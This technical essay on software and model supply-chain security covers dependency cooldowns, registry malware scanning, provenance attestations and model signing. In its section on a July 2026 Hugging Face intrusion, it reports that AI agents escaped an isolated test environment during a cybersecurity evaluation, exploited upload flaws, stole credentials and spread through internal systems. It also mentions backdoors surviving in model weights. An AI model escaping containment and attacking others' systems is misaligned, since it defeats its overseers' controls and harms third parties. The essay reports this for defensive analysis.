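Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* goes further, arguing that some malicious packages look normal until they reach the right environment, and that a 30-day-old release is not safe just because of its age. The article recommends Firewall, a Sonatype product that rates new releases and blocks suspicious ones, as the alternative. The objection is still sound. But Firewall also holds suspicious releases until it rates them safe, so Sonatype is proposing a delay that ends with a check rather than on a set date. The article accepts a short minimum age as an extra layer of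 defence.

Woodruff claims that cooldowns stop the majority of attackers, though Willison quotes the original essay as saying they won't stop all of them. The claim depends on how much attackers lose by keeping their code dormant. Code that stays dormant for ten days steals no passwords in that time. If a scanner recognises it on day nine, people who installed it on day seven can remove it before it has done anything. An attacker has to stay hidden for three weeks to catch users on Snyk's 21-day setting.

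The attacks discovered so far show little sign of a change in tactics. The latest of Jurković's five, a new attack on LiteLLM on 21 October 2026, came two months after Dependabot's default changed. Its code ran as soon as Python started, and PyPI removed it after 1 hour 43 minutes. This is weak reassurance, because an attack that has successfully stayed dormant would not have been discovered yet.

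### Urgent security fixes

For an update that closes a security hole, c is the daily chance that someone exploits the hole multiplied by the resulting loss, rather than the inconvenience of waiting. If a break-in through the hole also costs $5 million, the week's wait in the worked example costs more than it saves once the chance of exploitation exceeds about 1 in 90,000 a day. The chance is well above that for any hole attackers are actively using, so a workable policy has to exempt urgent fixes.

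Tools let urgent updates skip the wait in several ways. Dependabot proposes security updates at once and, for those updates, sets the JavaScript installers pnpm and Yarn to ignore the project's own cooldown. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the wait automatically if the version in use has a published advisory. In the version planned for Rust, the programmer requests one exact release by name, and the project's lock file records the choice. This design has no list of exempt packages, so it avoids the common problem of people adding a package to the list in an emergency and never removing it.

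Most exemptions for security fixes depend on someone having announced the vulnerability, but the fix often comes out first. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) traced vulnerabilities in Maven, the main package system for Java. In about 82% of the 593 cases where they could establish the whole order of events, the fixed version came out before the vulnerability appeared in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Until the vulnerability is announced, a cooldown delays the fix like any other update.

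This delay does little harm while the vulnerability is secret, but attackers may already know about it. In 216 of the 487 cases in which the fix came out before the advisory, a public report had described the problem before the fix. An attacker can also find the vulnerability by comparing the old code with the new. Still, the exemption applies once the advisory appears, so the cooldown can delay the fix by at most its own length.

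A seven-day cooldown is short compared with the delays people already accept, and it does much less harm as part of automatic updating than as an excuse for not updating. In 85% of the 1,677 cases that Hasan and colleagues could date, the project adopted the repaired version after the public announcement. The median time from release to adoption was 10.4 days where Dependabot was set to propose routine updates and 110.6 days where there was no sign of Dependabot. Projects that use Dependabot may be better run in other ways, so the difference may not all be due to the bot. But even if a cooldown added a full week to the 10.4 days, those projects would get their fixes about three months sooner than projects without Dependabot.

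Attackers could also exploit an exemption. insanitybit describes how an attacker could publish a malicious version, then get an advisory issued against an older one, so that everyone's tools install the new release without waiting. The attacker would have to persuade whoever runs the advisory database, and the claim would draw attention to the release, but an automatic exemption still depends on those people not being fooled. Nesbitt argues in *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (2026) that urgent fixes need a reviewed way to bypass the waiting period, and would like it funded as a shared service so that each project doesn't have to invent its own.

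### Pinning

Pinning is a less strict cooldown than it looks. A pinned version stays the same until someone changes it, but a project can pin only the packages it names itself. The typical GitHub project that He and colleagues studied named 11 packages, and those brought in another 150. The maintainers of the 11 packages decide which versions of the other 150 are acceptable, and they mostly accept new ones automatically.

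He and colleagues simulated the effect on 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects. They rebuilt each project's full set of dependencies at five dates over a year, once as it was and once with every directly named package pinned. Then they counted the links through which a new release could still enter automatically. Where n is the number of packages in the full set, pinning changed the logarithm of that count by about

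−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n)

This means roughly 28% fewer open links for a project with 10 dependencies, 12% fewer for one with 100, and 6% more for one with 1,000. The benefit disappears at 498 dependencies, and 26% of the GitHub projects had at least that many.

Pinning can backfire because of how npm resolves version conflicts. If two packages need the same third package, npm looks for one version that works for both. A pin makes such a version harder to find, so npm more often installs two versions side by side, and each may bring in further packages that update automatically. Other package managers generally allow only one version, so pinning there would probably help only slightly rather than do harm. As expected, with nobody updating the pins, the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities also rose, from 2.1 to 2.7.

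He and colleagues recommend a lock file instead, which freezes the versions of all the packages a project uses, including those it never named. Only 44% of the GitHub projects stored one with their code. A project with a lock file still needs a cooldown, because whenever someone refreshes the file, the tool picks new versions of every package the project hasn't fixed to one version. The cooldown limits how new those versions can be, which is why it matters that a cooldown like pnpm's covers the dependencies of dependencies.

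A library's lock file has no effect on the projects that use the library. He and colleagues therefore also simulated a change to npm that would let maintainers pass on their frozen sets. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages did so and reviewed every update, the average reach of an attack on an important package would fall by about 76%. With npm as it is, the same effort would reduce it by about 30%. Both figures assume that the reviewers catch every malicious update without delay, so they are upper limits.

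### A cooldown that did nothing

In May 2026 a cooldown had no effect because the project using it had pinned an old version of its installer. Hsu (2026), in *Postmortem*, reconstructs the incident at Nx, a company that makes build tools for programmers. On the evening of 11 May an attacker published 84 malicious versions of TanStack packages. An Nx contributor then installed the dependencies of a project outside the company. That project had a seven-day cooldown in its settings, but it also pinned the installer, pnpm, to version 10.14, and pnpm has supported the setting only since 10.16. The old version ignored the setting without a warning and installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old.

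Within about a minute, the malware had stolen the contributor's GitHub token and the attacker was using it. This continued on and off for the next five days, and nobody noticed. On 18 May the attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for VS Code, in the contributor's name. At the time, any core contributor could release the extension without a second person's approval.

A maintainer happened to read the email that Microsoft's marketplace sends after every upload, knew that no release was due, and withdrew the malicious version 17 minutes after the upload. Open VSX, a second marketplace, sends no such emails, and the version stayed there for 36 minutes. Paterson had proposed notifying maintainers before a release goes out, which could have prevented every installation.

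Microsoft counted 28 installations, but Nx recorded about 6,000 activations of the malicious version. Editors install extension updates automatically, which may explain part of the gap. GitHub was one of the victims. Its head of security said the extension was the origin of a break-in in which attackers copied about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories (Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*).

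A working cooldown of even two hours would have stopped the chain on 11 May. It might also have stopped most of the damage on 18 May, since the malicious version was on each marketplace for less than the two hours by which VS Code now delays automatic updates. Hsu advises teams to require pnpm 10.16 or later and to make builds fail on older versions. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that npm and pnpm have since begun to reject settings they don't recognise. Older versions don't, so the surest way to check that a cooldown works is to try installing a package published an hour ago and see whether the installation is blocked.

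A cooldown can also count from the wrong date. For GitHub Actions (reusable steps in automated builds), Nesbitt found that Dependabot counts from the day the programmer committed the code, not the day of the release, so a version committed 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day rule. Model hubs also keep files in version histories, so a cooldown for models would have to count from when the hub received the file.

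Jurković enforced the wait with a proxy, a server that relays downloads from the registries to the company, instead of relying on each machine's settings. It hides any npm or PyPI release less than seven days old, even from a machine with a missing configuration file or an outdated installer. In the first 12 days it refused 71 downloads, and the ones Jurković checked were all ordinary releases of well-known tools. It also records who downloaded what, which helps if a release turns out to be malicious after the wait. But the proxy imposes no wait on Java or Go packages, and container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, bypass it. A company that wants the same protection for models and datasets would have to send those downloads through a proxy as well.

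## Scanning and vetting during the wait

Waiting helps only if someone examines the package in the meantime. Registries differ in who does this and how, and some leave it entirely to outsiders.

### npm scans before release

npm was already scanning packages before July 2026, but only after users could install them. GitHub, which runs npm, wrote in April that it scanned every version and that a person confirmed each detection before npm acted. The scan now comes first, and the usual five minutes can stretch to 15 or more at busy times and for large packages. Until it finishes, the publisher can't withdraw the release, so a maintainer who spots a release they never made has to wait for it to go live.

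If npm blocks a release, the publisher may be able to appeal. Some legitimate packages, such as tools for testing a network's defences, contain code that looks like malware. GitHub now requires their maintainers to declare this, explain the purpose in a text file and publish with a second login factor. Later versions must keep the declaration. It is meant to help reviewers with false alarms and won't identify attackers, because they won't declare their packages. Declaring a package doesn't guarantee its publication.

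### PyPI quarantines after a report

PyPI publishes first and acts on reports. Before August 2024, an administrator could only delete a reported project, which was practically irreversible. Administrators can now quarantine a project instead, which is reversible because it only hides the project from the index that installers read. Owners and security researchers can still see its status. PyPI also has a weaker measure, "yanking", which marks a release as bad but leaves it installable.

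PyPI quarantines whole projects because most reported malware came in new projects with a single release. It considered malicious releases of established projects rare and put off handling them separately. LiteLLM and Telnyx were both established projects that had malicious releases.

PyPI cleared only one of the first 140 or so projects, and even that one had contained obfuscated code, which PyPI forbids, until its owner corrected it. Reports that a person then checked had therefore led to almost no mistakes.

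Automatic quarantine, which PyPI used against the Telnyx attack, removes that check, so PyPI needed a rule for which reports to believe. Its first proposal, meant to cover nights and weekends, required reports from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one other user. Ordinary users could not have triggered a quarantine without a trusted researcher, which would have made it harder to take down a rival's project with false reports.

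### gem.coop and Debian rely on other people

gem.coop, a community-run server for Ruby packages, offers a second index that leaves out anything less than 48 hours old. A programmer changes one line in a project's settings to use it, and can still name individual packages to fetch from the main index if they contain urgent fixes. gem.coop (2026) doesn't describe any examination of its own during the 48 hours. It expects security companies to scan the newest packages on the ordinary index.

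Debian requires a new package to spend 2 to 10 days in its "unstable" collection, depending on the urgency of the upload, before moving to "testing". The package must also build on every type of processor that the version in testing supports, must not make other packages impossible to install, and must not introduce new release-critical bugs, according to Debian.

The program that decides whether a Debian package moves from unstable to testing repeats its checks with the latest information. Debian's *A short introduction to migrations* gives the example of a package that passes at first but later fails because someone has filed a serious bug against it. An unfinished automatic test also holds back a package that has waited long enough, as Debian (2023) confirmed to a maintainer. For a time, test results also changed the length of the wait. Under the rules in Debian's *autopkgtest results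 influencing migration from unstable to testing* (2018), a package whose tests showed no new failures waited two days instead of five, while new failures added ten days.

These conditions establish that a package works, not that it is free of malware, and a package with a backdoor can work perfectly well. Debian's delay catches an attack only if someone who uses or reads the package in unstable notices a problem, so it depends on early users in the way Paterson dislikes. The delay also slows security fixes. Debian's *Current Issues Affecting Testing* warns that they reach testing at least two days late, and later still if related packages hold them up.

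### Old releases that gain new files

Since 8 July 2026, PyPI has banned adding files to releases more than 14 days old, which affects honest projects as well as attackers. A Python release often consists of several files, built for different operating systems and versions of Python. Some maintainers used to add a file to an old release when a new version of Python came out.

As an estimate of the disruption, PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* reports that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. Those projects now have to publish a new version instead, which will be subject to its own cooldown.

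The safety engineer first proposed a limit of seven days, according to Hopper (2026), in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*. The longer limit leaves a gap for users with a seven-day cooldown if their tool counts from the day the release first appeared rather than from each file's own upload time. Such a tool will immediately accept a malicious file added on day ten. PyPI also tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because their tools have no standard way to check whether a release is closed.

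### The arithmetic of false alarms

npm receives over 30,000 packages a day. GitHub pointed out in April that even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate publishes daily. A false-positive rate is the share of harmless packages that a scanner wrongly flags, and 1% of about 30,000 is 300.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common malware is. If m is the malicious share of uploads, r the share of malware that the scanner catches and q the false-positive rate, then

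share of alarms that are correct = m·r ÷ (m·r + (1 − m)·q)

GitHub says that hundreds of new packages a day contain malicious code. Suppose the number is 300, or 1% of uploads, and a scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of harmless packages. It then raises 270 correct alarms and 297 false ones, so fewer than half of its alarms are correct. If the number is instead 46 a day, a lower estimate that circulated earlier in 2026, only about 12% of the alarms are correct.

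Someone has to sort these alarms. *One Detector Fits All* uses an estimate of one minute per alarm, based on interviews with PyPI's maintainers. At that speed, sorting 567 alarms a day takes about nine and a half hours. GitHub could pay for that, but PyPI's maintainers said they had about 20 minutes a week. PyPI had tried automatic scanning in 2020 and gave it up two years later because of the false alarms. GitHub had similar trouble with the malware warnings it sends to programmers and paused them in 2022, because private packages often shared a name with a malicious public one, according to GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026).

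The harm from a false alarm depends on what the registry does next. Blocking 300 honest releases a day would force 300 publishers to appeal, but holding them for a few hours would only be a nuisance. Because npm can also hold a release for review, it can reserve blocking for cases where the scanner is nearly certain and hold the doubtful ones.

### How well detectors perform

The detector in *One Detector Fits All* can run at different levels of sensitivity. Its 37-day trial on PyPI, described earlier, covered 91,949 packages, including 216 that the researchers knew to be malicious.

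| Highest false-positive rate allowed | Malicious packages caught | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 (36%) | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 2.2 |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 21 |
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 247 |
| 30% | 208 (96%) | 743 |

The researchers recommend the 0.1% setting for PyPI. Sorting its false alarms takes at most 20 minutes a week, but it misses more than half of the known malware. Moving to 1% would catch another 88 packages and raise 700 more false alarms, or about eight for each extra package caught. Sorting the false alarms would then take about 21 minutes a day. By paying someone for that time, PyPI could catch most of the malware that the 0.1% setting misses. Moving to 10% makes much less sense, because it would raise over 500 more false alarms for each further malicious package caught.

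*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. One tool caught 99% of the malware, but half of its alarms were false. Another's alarms were almost all correct, but it caught only 46%. Detection is difficult because harmless and malicious packages use the same functions. A package that starts other programs may be building software or stealing passwords, and the tool has to infer which.

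The best tool, IntelGuard, has a language model compare each package with descriptions of known malware. It caught 94% of the malware, and 98% of its alarms were correct. Nearly half of the test packages were malicious, so the share of correct alarms would be far lower on a registry, where malicious packages are much rarer. IntelGuard wrongly flagged 108 of the 7,288 harmless packages, or 1.5%. On npm, with 300 malicious uploads among 30,000 a day, that rate would produce about 440 false alarms daily, and only 39% of alarms would be correct. The true figure may be somewhat better, since popular packages tend to set off more false alarms than obscure ones.

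Requiring two tools to agree helps less when they tend to flag the same harmless packages. GuardDog, the best of the conventional tools, flagged about 179 harmless packages. If its mistakes were unrelated to IntelGuard's, IntelGuard would have flagged about three of those too. Based on the published rates, it flagged about 29, and both tools caught only 86% of the malware. The same problem could affect PyPI's automatic quarantine, because two trusted researchers who use similar scanners may both report the same harmless package.

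A detector also gets worse if malware changes. One trained on past examples caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Detection fell because the malicious code had become shorter and plainer, and so looked more like ordinary code, not because attackers had become better at hiding it.

A company can use a more sensitive setting than a registry because it needs to scan only what it installs. *One Detector Fits All* also tested its detector at the 10% setting on 1,596 new files from packages that a multinational company used. The detector raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, just over one a day. None of those packages came under attack in that time, so the trial couldn't show how much malware the setting would catch.

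GitHub began offering companies a filter of this kind in October 2026. The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026) describes a proxy for npm downloads, similar to Jurković's. It can combine a minimum age, one day by default, with checks on the package itself, and administrators can approve exceptions. One check blocks versions that introduce an install script, which is code that runs automatically during installation. Guo and colleagues found that 72% of their malicious packages abused such scripts, while an earlier study they cite found them in only 2.2% of all packages. If that share also holds for new releases, blocking every release with a script would stop about 650 harmless ones a day on npm. For a company receiving 43 new files a day, as in the trial, it would stop about one a day.

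### Whether five minutes is enough

OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the npm scan but predicts that it will catch only known patterns. It argues that the five-minute delay is too short to run a package in a sandbox and watch what it does. It also says the delay contradicts GitHub's earlier statement that a person confirms each detection.

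The timings in Guo and colleagues' comparison don't support the first argument. A tool that ran packages in a sandbox took 18 seconds per package, and the slowest tool, which queries a language model several times, took 146 seconds. Scanning 30,000 packages a day would keep about six machines busy with the sandbox tool, or 51 with the slowest. Accuracy is the bigger obstacle, since the sandbox tool wrongly flagged 64% of the harmless packages. There isn't necessarily a contradiction about human review either. The typical delay is five minutes, but most releases are harmless, so the few that npm holds can wait much longer for a person to review them. GitHub hasn't said whether a person confirms outright blocks.

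The prediction may still prove right. Guo and colleagues found that about 80% of the malicious packages they studied used no techniques to evade detection, which they attribute to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication. Attackers now have a reason to try evasion, which takes little effort. In *One Detector Fits All*, automatic rewriting that left the malware's behaviour unchanged got it past several leading detectors 87% of the time. OpenSourceMalware also complains, fairly, that GitHub has published neither a catch rate nor a false-positive rate. Without them, users can't tell how much malware the scan removes and have no basis for shortening their own cooldowns.

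A longer hold would help most with malware that the first scan misses but a later one would recognise. The 92 malicious packages that the PyPI detector caught at its recommended setting came from 22 campaigns, and attackers usually uploaded a campaign's packages within a few days. If an analyst identifies one package from a campaign on the second day, a registry with a three-day hold can search the packages it is still holding and block the rest of the batch, while a registry with a five-minute hold has already released them. For this to work, the registry has to repeat its scan before release, as Debian repeats its checks.

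A hold of several days protects much less against the dormant code and remotely fetched instructions described earlier. OpenSourceMalware also worries about a clean first version followed by a malicious update three weeks later, but this is less of a problem than it sounds because npm scans the update too.

Outside analysts can help during a hold only if they can access the package. They can download packages from gem.coop's ordinary index and Debian's unstable collection, but so can early users, who run the risk. A package that npm is holding isn't available to install, so the security firms that found the chalk and debug compromise and the TanStack attack may not be able to examine it either. PyPI considered a separate interface through which researchers could download quarantined files, but postponed the idea until it had decided who should have access. If npm extended its hold from minutes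 to days without such an interface, its own scanners and reviewers would have to do all the checking.

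## Checking where an artefact came from

A scanner checks a file for signs that it is harmful, and often misclassifies it. Checking where the file came from is more exact, because a hash or signature either matches or doesn't, but a file from the expected source can still be malicious.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A project that has recorded a file's hash can tell if anyone later swaps the file. PyPI's advice after the LiteLLM attack notes that `pip freeze`, a common way to record a project's Python packages, doesn't give this protection because it records only names and version numbers. A hash fetched from the same server as the file is weak evidence, because an attacker who controls the server can replace both.

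A signature also identifies a file's maker, who computes it from the file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. Managing the keys has always been the difficulty. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites a finding that only about 4% of PyPI projects listed a signature in 2016, and a later one that many PyPI signatures couldn't be checked because the public key was missing. Anyone who steals a private key can also make signatures that look just like the owner's.

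Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for long-lived keys. The signer proves their identity through an existing account, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs with a new key and then discards the key. Sigstore records the signature in Rekor, a public log that anyone can search and nobody can delete entries from unnoticed. Maintainers can watch the log for signatures they never made.

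A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how a file was built. The usual format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software builds. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA attestation lists the build service, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the dependencies.

### One package from commit to install

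The JavaScript package axios has about 101 million downloads a week. Version 1.14.0, a legitimate release from 2026, shows how the parts fit together.

1. A maintainer commits the source code to GitHub. Git identifies the commit by a hash, and the maintainer attaches a tag with the version number.
2. GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, runs the project's release workflow, a script that packs the source into the file users will download.
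3. GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived token that identifies its repository. npm compares this with the publisher that the maintainers registered beforehand, and accepts the upload if they match. Registries call this trusted publishing. It needs no permanent upload key that someone could steal.
4. The workflow uses its GitHub identity to get a Sigstore certificate. It then signs an attestation that contains the package's hash, the repository, the commit and the workflow, and Sigstore logs the signature.
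5. The user's installer checks the downloaded file against the hash in npm's index. A separate command, `npm audit signatures`, checks the attestation.
6. The user, or a tool acting for them, checks that the repository is the one they expected.

The last step matters because an attacker can build malware in their own repository and get a valid attestation for it. The attestation also doesn't prove who wrote the code. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on only 17.6% of 5.87 billion public commits.

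PyPI has a similar system, which accepts uploads from GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. PyPI says attestations let users notice a release made outside a project's usual workflow.

The SLSA build levels describe how hard it is to forge the attestation, not how safe the code is.

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies a record of how they built the package, which may be unsigned |
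| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing secrets away from the build's own steps |

### Malicious releases with valid attestations

AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* lists five attacks on npm packages: Nx in August 2025, then axios, the Bitwarden command-line tool, TanStack and node-ipc between March and May 2026. All five were over within a day, so a one-day cooldown would have blocked them. AWS says several of the attacks produced valid provenance attestations, but doesn't say which.

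"Several" may overstate how many of the five attacks AWS discusses involved malicious packages with valid provenance. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls the TanStack attack of 11 May the first documented case on npm. If that is correct, only TanStack and node-ipc could qualify.

The TanStack attacker published to npm without stealing an upload key. According to AppSec Santa (2026), they planted 1.1 GB of files in the cache that the project's release workflow would later load. When the workflow ran, the attacker's code copied the identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish malicious versions of 42 packages. These versions had attestations that pointed to the correct repository and workflow, so a user who carried out all six steps above would have found nothing wrong.

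SLSA (2026) acknowledges that valid provenance did not protect users here. The attestations correctly recorded where the build ran, but that run included the attacker's code. SLSA level 3 should prevent this, since it requires that no build can poison another's cache and that build steps cannot reach the signing secrets. But npm accepts packages without attestations, so it can't be relied on to enforce level 3.

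TanStack's report on the attack, quoted by AppSec Santa, identifies another gap: once a project sets up trusted publishing, "any code path in the workflow can mint a publish-capable token". PyPI recommends a GitHub setting that requires a person to approve each publication. This would help, but it might not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the planted code could have waited for the maintainers to approve a genuine release.

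A one-day cooldown would have worked because it doesn't rely on the attestation and would have been longer than the exposure window. AWS gives TanStack's window as 30 minutes, but that is probably closer to the detection delay, since the Nx contributor described earlier installed one of the packages 77 minutes after it was published.

### Attacks that a missing attestation would have exposed

In the axios attack of March 2026, the attacker used a long-lived npm token to publish version 1.14.1 directly from the command line. CodeAnt AI compares the registry's records for the real and malicious versions. Version 1.14.0 came from GitHub Actions and matched a tagged commit, while 1.14.1 had no matching commit, no attestation and a different email address for the publisher. Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, noticed that 1.14.1 had no matching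 release on GitHub either.

A rule that rejects any release without an attestation when earlier releases had one would have blocked 1.14.1 as soon as it was published. npm has no such rule, although pnpm offers one as an option. Scanning was too slow to prevent the first infections, which VentureBeat (2026) reports came after 89 seconds, while the security firm Socket took six minutes to flag the malware.

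The token still worked because axios had not revoked it after setting up trusted publishing. Willison understood at the time that axios had not yet adopted trusted publishing, but at least release 1.14.0 had used it, according to that release's record. A project that adopts trusted publishing also has to revoke its old tokens, or a thief can still use them.

A missing-attestation rule can protect only packages whose earlier versions had attestations. In Santos-Grueiro's census, only 12% of the malicious npm versions came from such packages. LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted trusted publishing only after they were attacked. If they had no attestations before then, the rule would have missed their malicious releases.

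An attacker who takes over a whole account, as in the chalk and debug case, might register their own repository as the trusted publisher. New releases would then have valid attestations, but for a different repository, so a tool should also check whether the repository has changed. Part of the xz backdoor was in the released archive but not in the public repository. Building the release directly from the repository would have left that part out, or forced the attacker to commit it where others could see it. Neither measure helps when a trusted maintainer turns hostile and keeps using the normal workflow.

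### Signing models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for model signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. The signing tool hashes every file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model doesn't change. The signer can use an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore, and the user checks the hashes and the signer's identity.

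This gives less information than a package's provenance attestation. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes claims about integrity (these are the files I released), provenance (this is how I made them) and properties, such as a test score. When CoSAI was writing, the OpenSSF tool covered only integrity, and signed provenance was planned for later. Even with signed provenance, users would mostly have to trust the producer. They can rebuild a small package to check it, but few can afford to retrain a large model.

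CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It advises users to verify the signature just before loading the model. An attacker who hacked the hub could then no longer alter the model unnoticed. A hub can also check signatures on upload and reject files that the signed list doesn't cover.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* uses Meta's Llama 3.1 as an example. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA released those files, not that they match Meta's. NVIDIA's instructions also tell users to download its certificate from NGC. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so it is safer to use a certificate saved earlier.

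OpenSSF helped build a prototype that automatically signs models when authors upload them to Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets. This makes signing easy, but the signature can't reveal tampering that happened before the upload.

The latest signing rate for Hugging Face seems to be from 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* cites a study that found it was about as low as the rates for npm and PyPI, where under 1% of packages had signed releases on GitHub. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that open model hubs still rarely have signatures covering a whole release. Publishers often sign only the weights, so an attacker can change the templates that wrap the user's text before the model receives it. Signing the whole release and verifying the signatures when the model runs prevents the attack that the paper describes.

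Few systems check signatures by default. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined KServe, widely used software for running models on clusters of servers. When a model comes from ordinary cloud storage or a hub, KServe downloads and uses whatever the remote server returns. Kliukovkin has proposed checking hashes and signatures at this step, and the KServe project is reviewing the design. Under it, KServe would not start a model whose signature is missing, since an attacker who can replace a model can also delete its signature.

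The time a hash check takes is no reason to skip it, because a file can be hashed as it downloads. In Kliukovkin's tests on a 140 GB file, this added less than 0.1% to the time, while hashing after the download added 53%.

### Compressed copies of models

Many people run a quantised model, a copy with its weights rounded to fewer bits so that it fits on ordinary hardware. Hugging Face (2026) says that the individuals and small groups who make and adapt such copies now influence a meaningful part of what typical users can run. The original maker's signature doesn't match the copy, because rounding changes the file. The person who made the copy can sign it, but they could also sign a copy with a backdoor.

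To connect the copy with the signed original, someone has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. Volunteers run this kind of test on Debian packages, and over 96% pass. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The inputs were obtainable for up to 148 of them, but none recorded the compiler settings, which GGUF has no field for.

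Reproducing the files is easier than the zero suggests. In a trial on four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced seven of eight files after supplying two details missing from the descriptions, a compiler setting that affects rounding and the precision used for each part of the model. They also had to use the publisher's calibration file, which guides the rounding, because recomputing it gave slightly different numbers. Until publishers record these details, users can avoid the problem by quantising the signed original themselves.

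An exact match still proves only that the conversion was honest. If the original weights contain a backdoor, an honest conversion may preserve it.

### What a dataset's record would need

CoSAI expects its method to extend to datasets once the software is ready. The OpenSSF format can already include dataset files in a signed list, which is enough to detect later changes. Establishing a dataset's full provenance is harder because it may have millions of sources and no single commit to start from.

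For each batch of examples, the record would need to include the address and date of collection, a hash of the content as collected, and the names of whoever wrote or labelled the examples, including any AI model that generated them. It would also need to list the exact version of every program that filtered or edited the batch, with hashes of the batch from before and after. Someone could then rerun the filtering and compare the results. They couldn't rerun the collection, because web pages change, so the publisher would have to keep the original content. In a recall, the record would show which batches to remove.

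Even a complete record would not show that the examples are harmless. It could prove that a web page contained certain text on a certain day, but an attacker may have written that text.

### Dates the uploader can't choose

A cooldown only works if the release date is trustworthy. npm and PyPI record the time of each upload themselves, so an attacker can't make a new release look old.

Git doesn't give this protection. A commit's date comes from the programmer's computer, and the programmer can set it to anything. Dependabot's cooldown for GitHub Actions relies on that date instead of the release date, so an attacker could get a new commit past it by giving the commit an old date. Nesbitt points out that Go modules, the Go language's packages, also come from Git tags and so have the same two possible dates, commit and release. Whoever controls a repository can also move a tag to a different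 commit. PyPI therefore advises projects to refer to commits by their hashes, although a hash fixes the content and doesn't show its age.

Sigstore's log supplies a second date that the signer can't choose, but a cooldown should start when the registry makes the file available to others. If it started at the log date, an attacker could sign a malicious package and wait a month before publishing it, and that month would count towards the cooldown. Nobody else could have scanned the package in that time, because the log contains the package's hash, not the package itself. The log is still useful as a check. If a release's upload date is well before its first signature in the log, someone may have falsified the upload date.

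Hugging Face repositories also use Git, so an uploader can backdate a commit to shorten the waiting period. A company that downloads models through its own proxy can prevent this by counting from the day the proxy first received a file with the same hash, though the wait may then start later than necessary.

Kliukovkin warns that an attacker who controls the storage can replace a model with an older one that has a genuine signature and perhaps a known flaw. The older model would pass the signature check, and its age would also get it through a cooldown. To prevent this, the user has to specify the expected version or hash as well as the signer.

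### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 intruders broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, raising the question of whether the models on the site were still genuine. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads. The intruders ran code on one machine, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

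The attackers were AI agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they were its own models, which had escaped from an isolated test environment while trying to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had not intended the attack.

Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the applications it hosts), and that it had verified its own container images and published packages as clean. The claim about models is weaker, because Hugging Face could have found no evidence of tampering without checking every file.

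The intruders got in through the processing software, so signatures would not have kept them out. But if producers had signed their models with keys that Hugging Face didn't hold, users could have checked those models without relying on the company's investigation. Hugging Face's own signatures would have been less reassuring, because the intruders might have reached the signing system. Users who had recorded a model's hash before that weekend could also have checked whether the model had changed. Anyone who first downloaded an unsigned model afterwards would have had to trust Hugging Face or find an independent copy to compare it with.

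## Admitting model files that may contain malicious code

Checking a model's hash and signature confirms which file it is, but not what will happen when it is opened. Malicious code that runs when a model is loaded is ordinary malware, so waiting should help as it does with software packages. This assumes that somebody examines new models during the wait and that the files the user eventually loads have not changed since it began, and neither assumption is safe on a model hub.

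### How loading a model can run code

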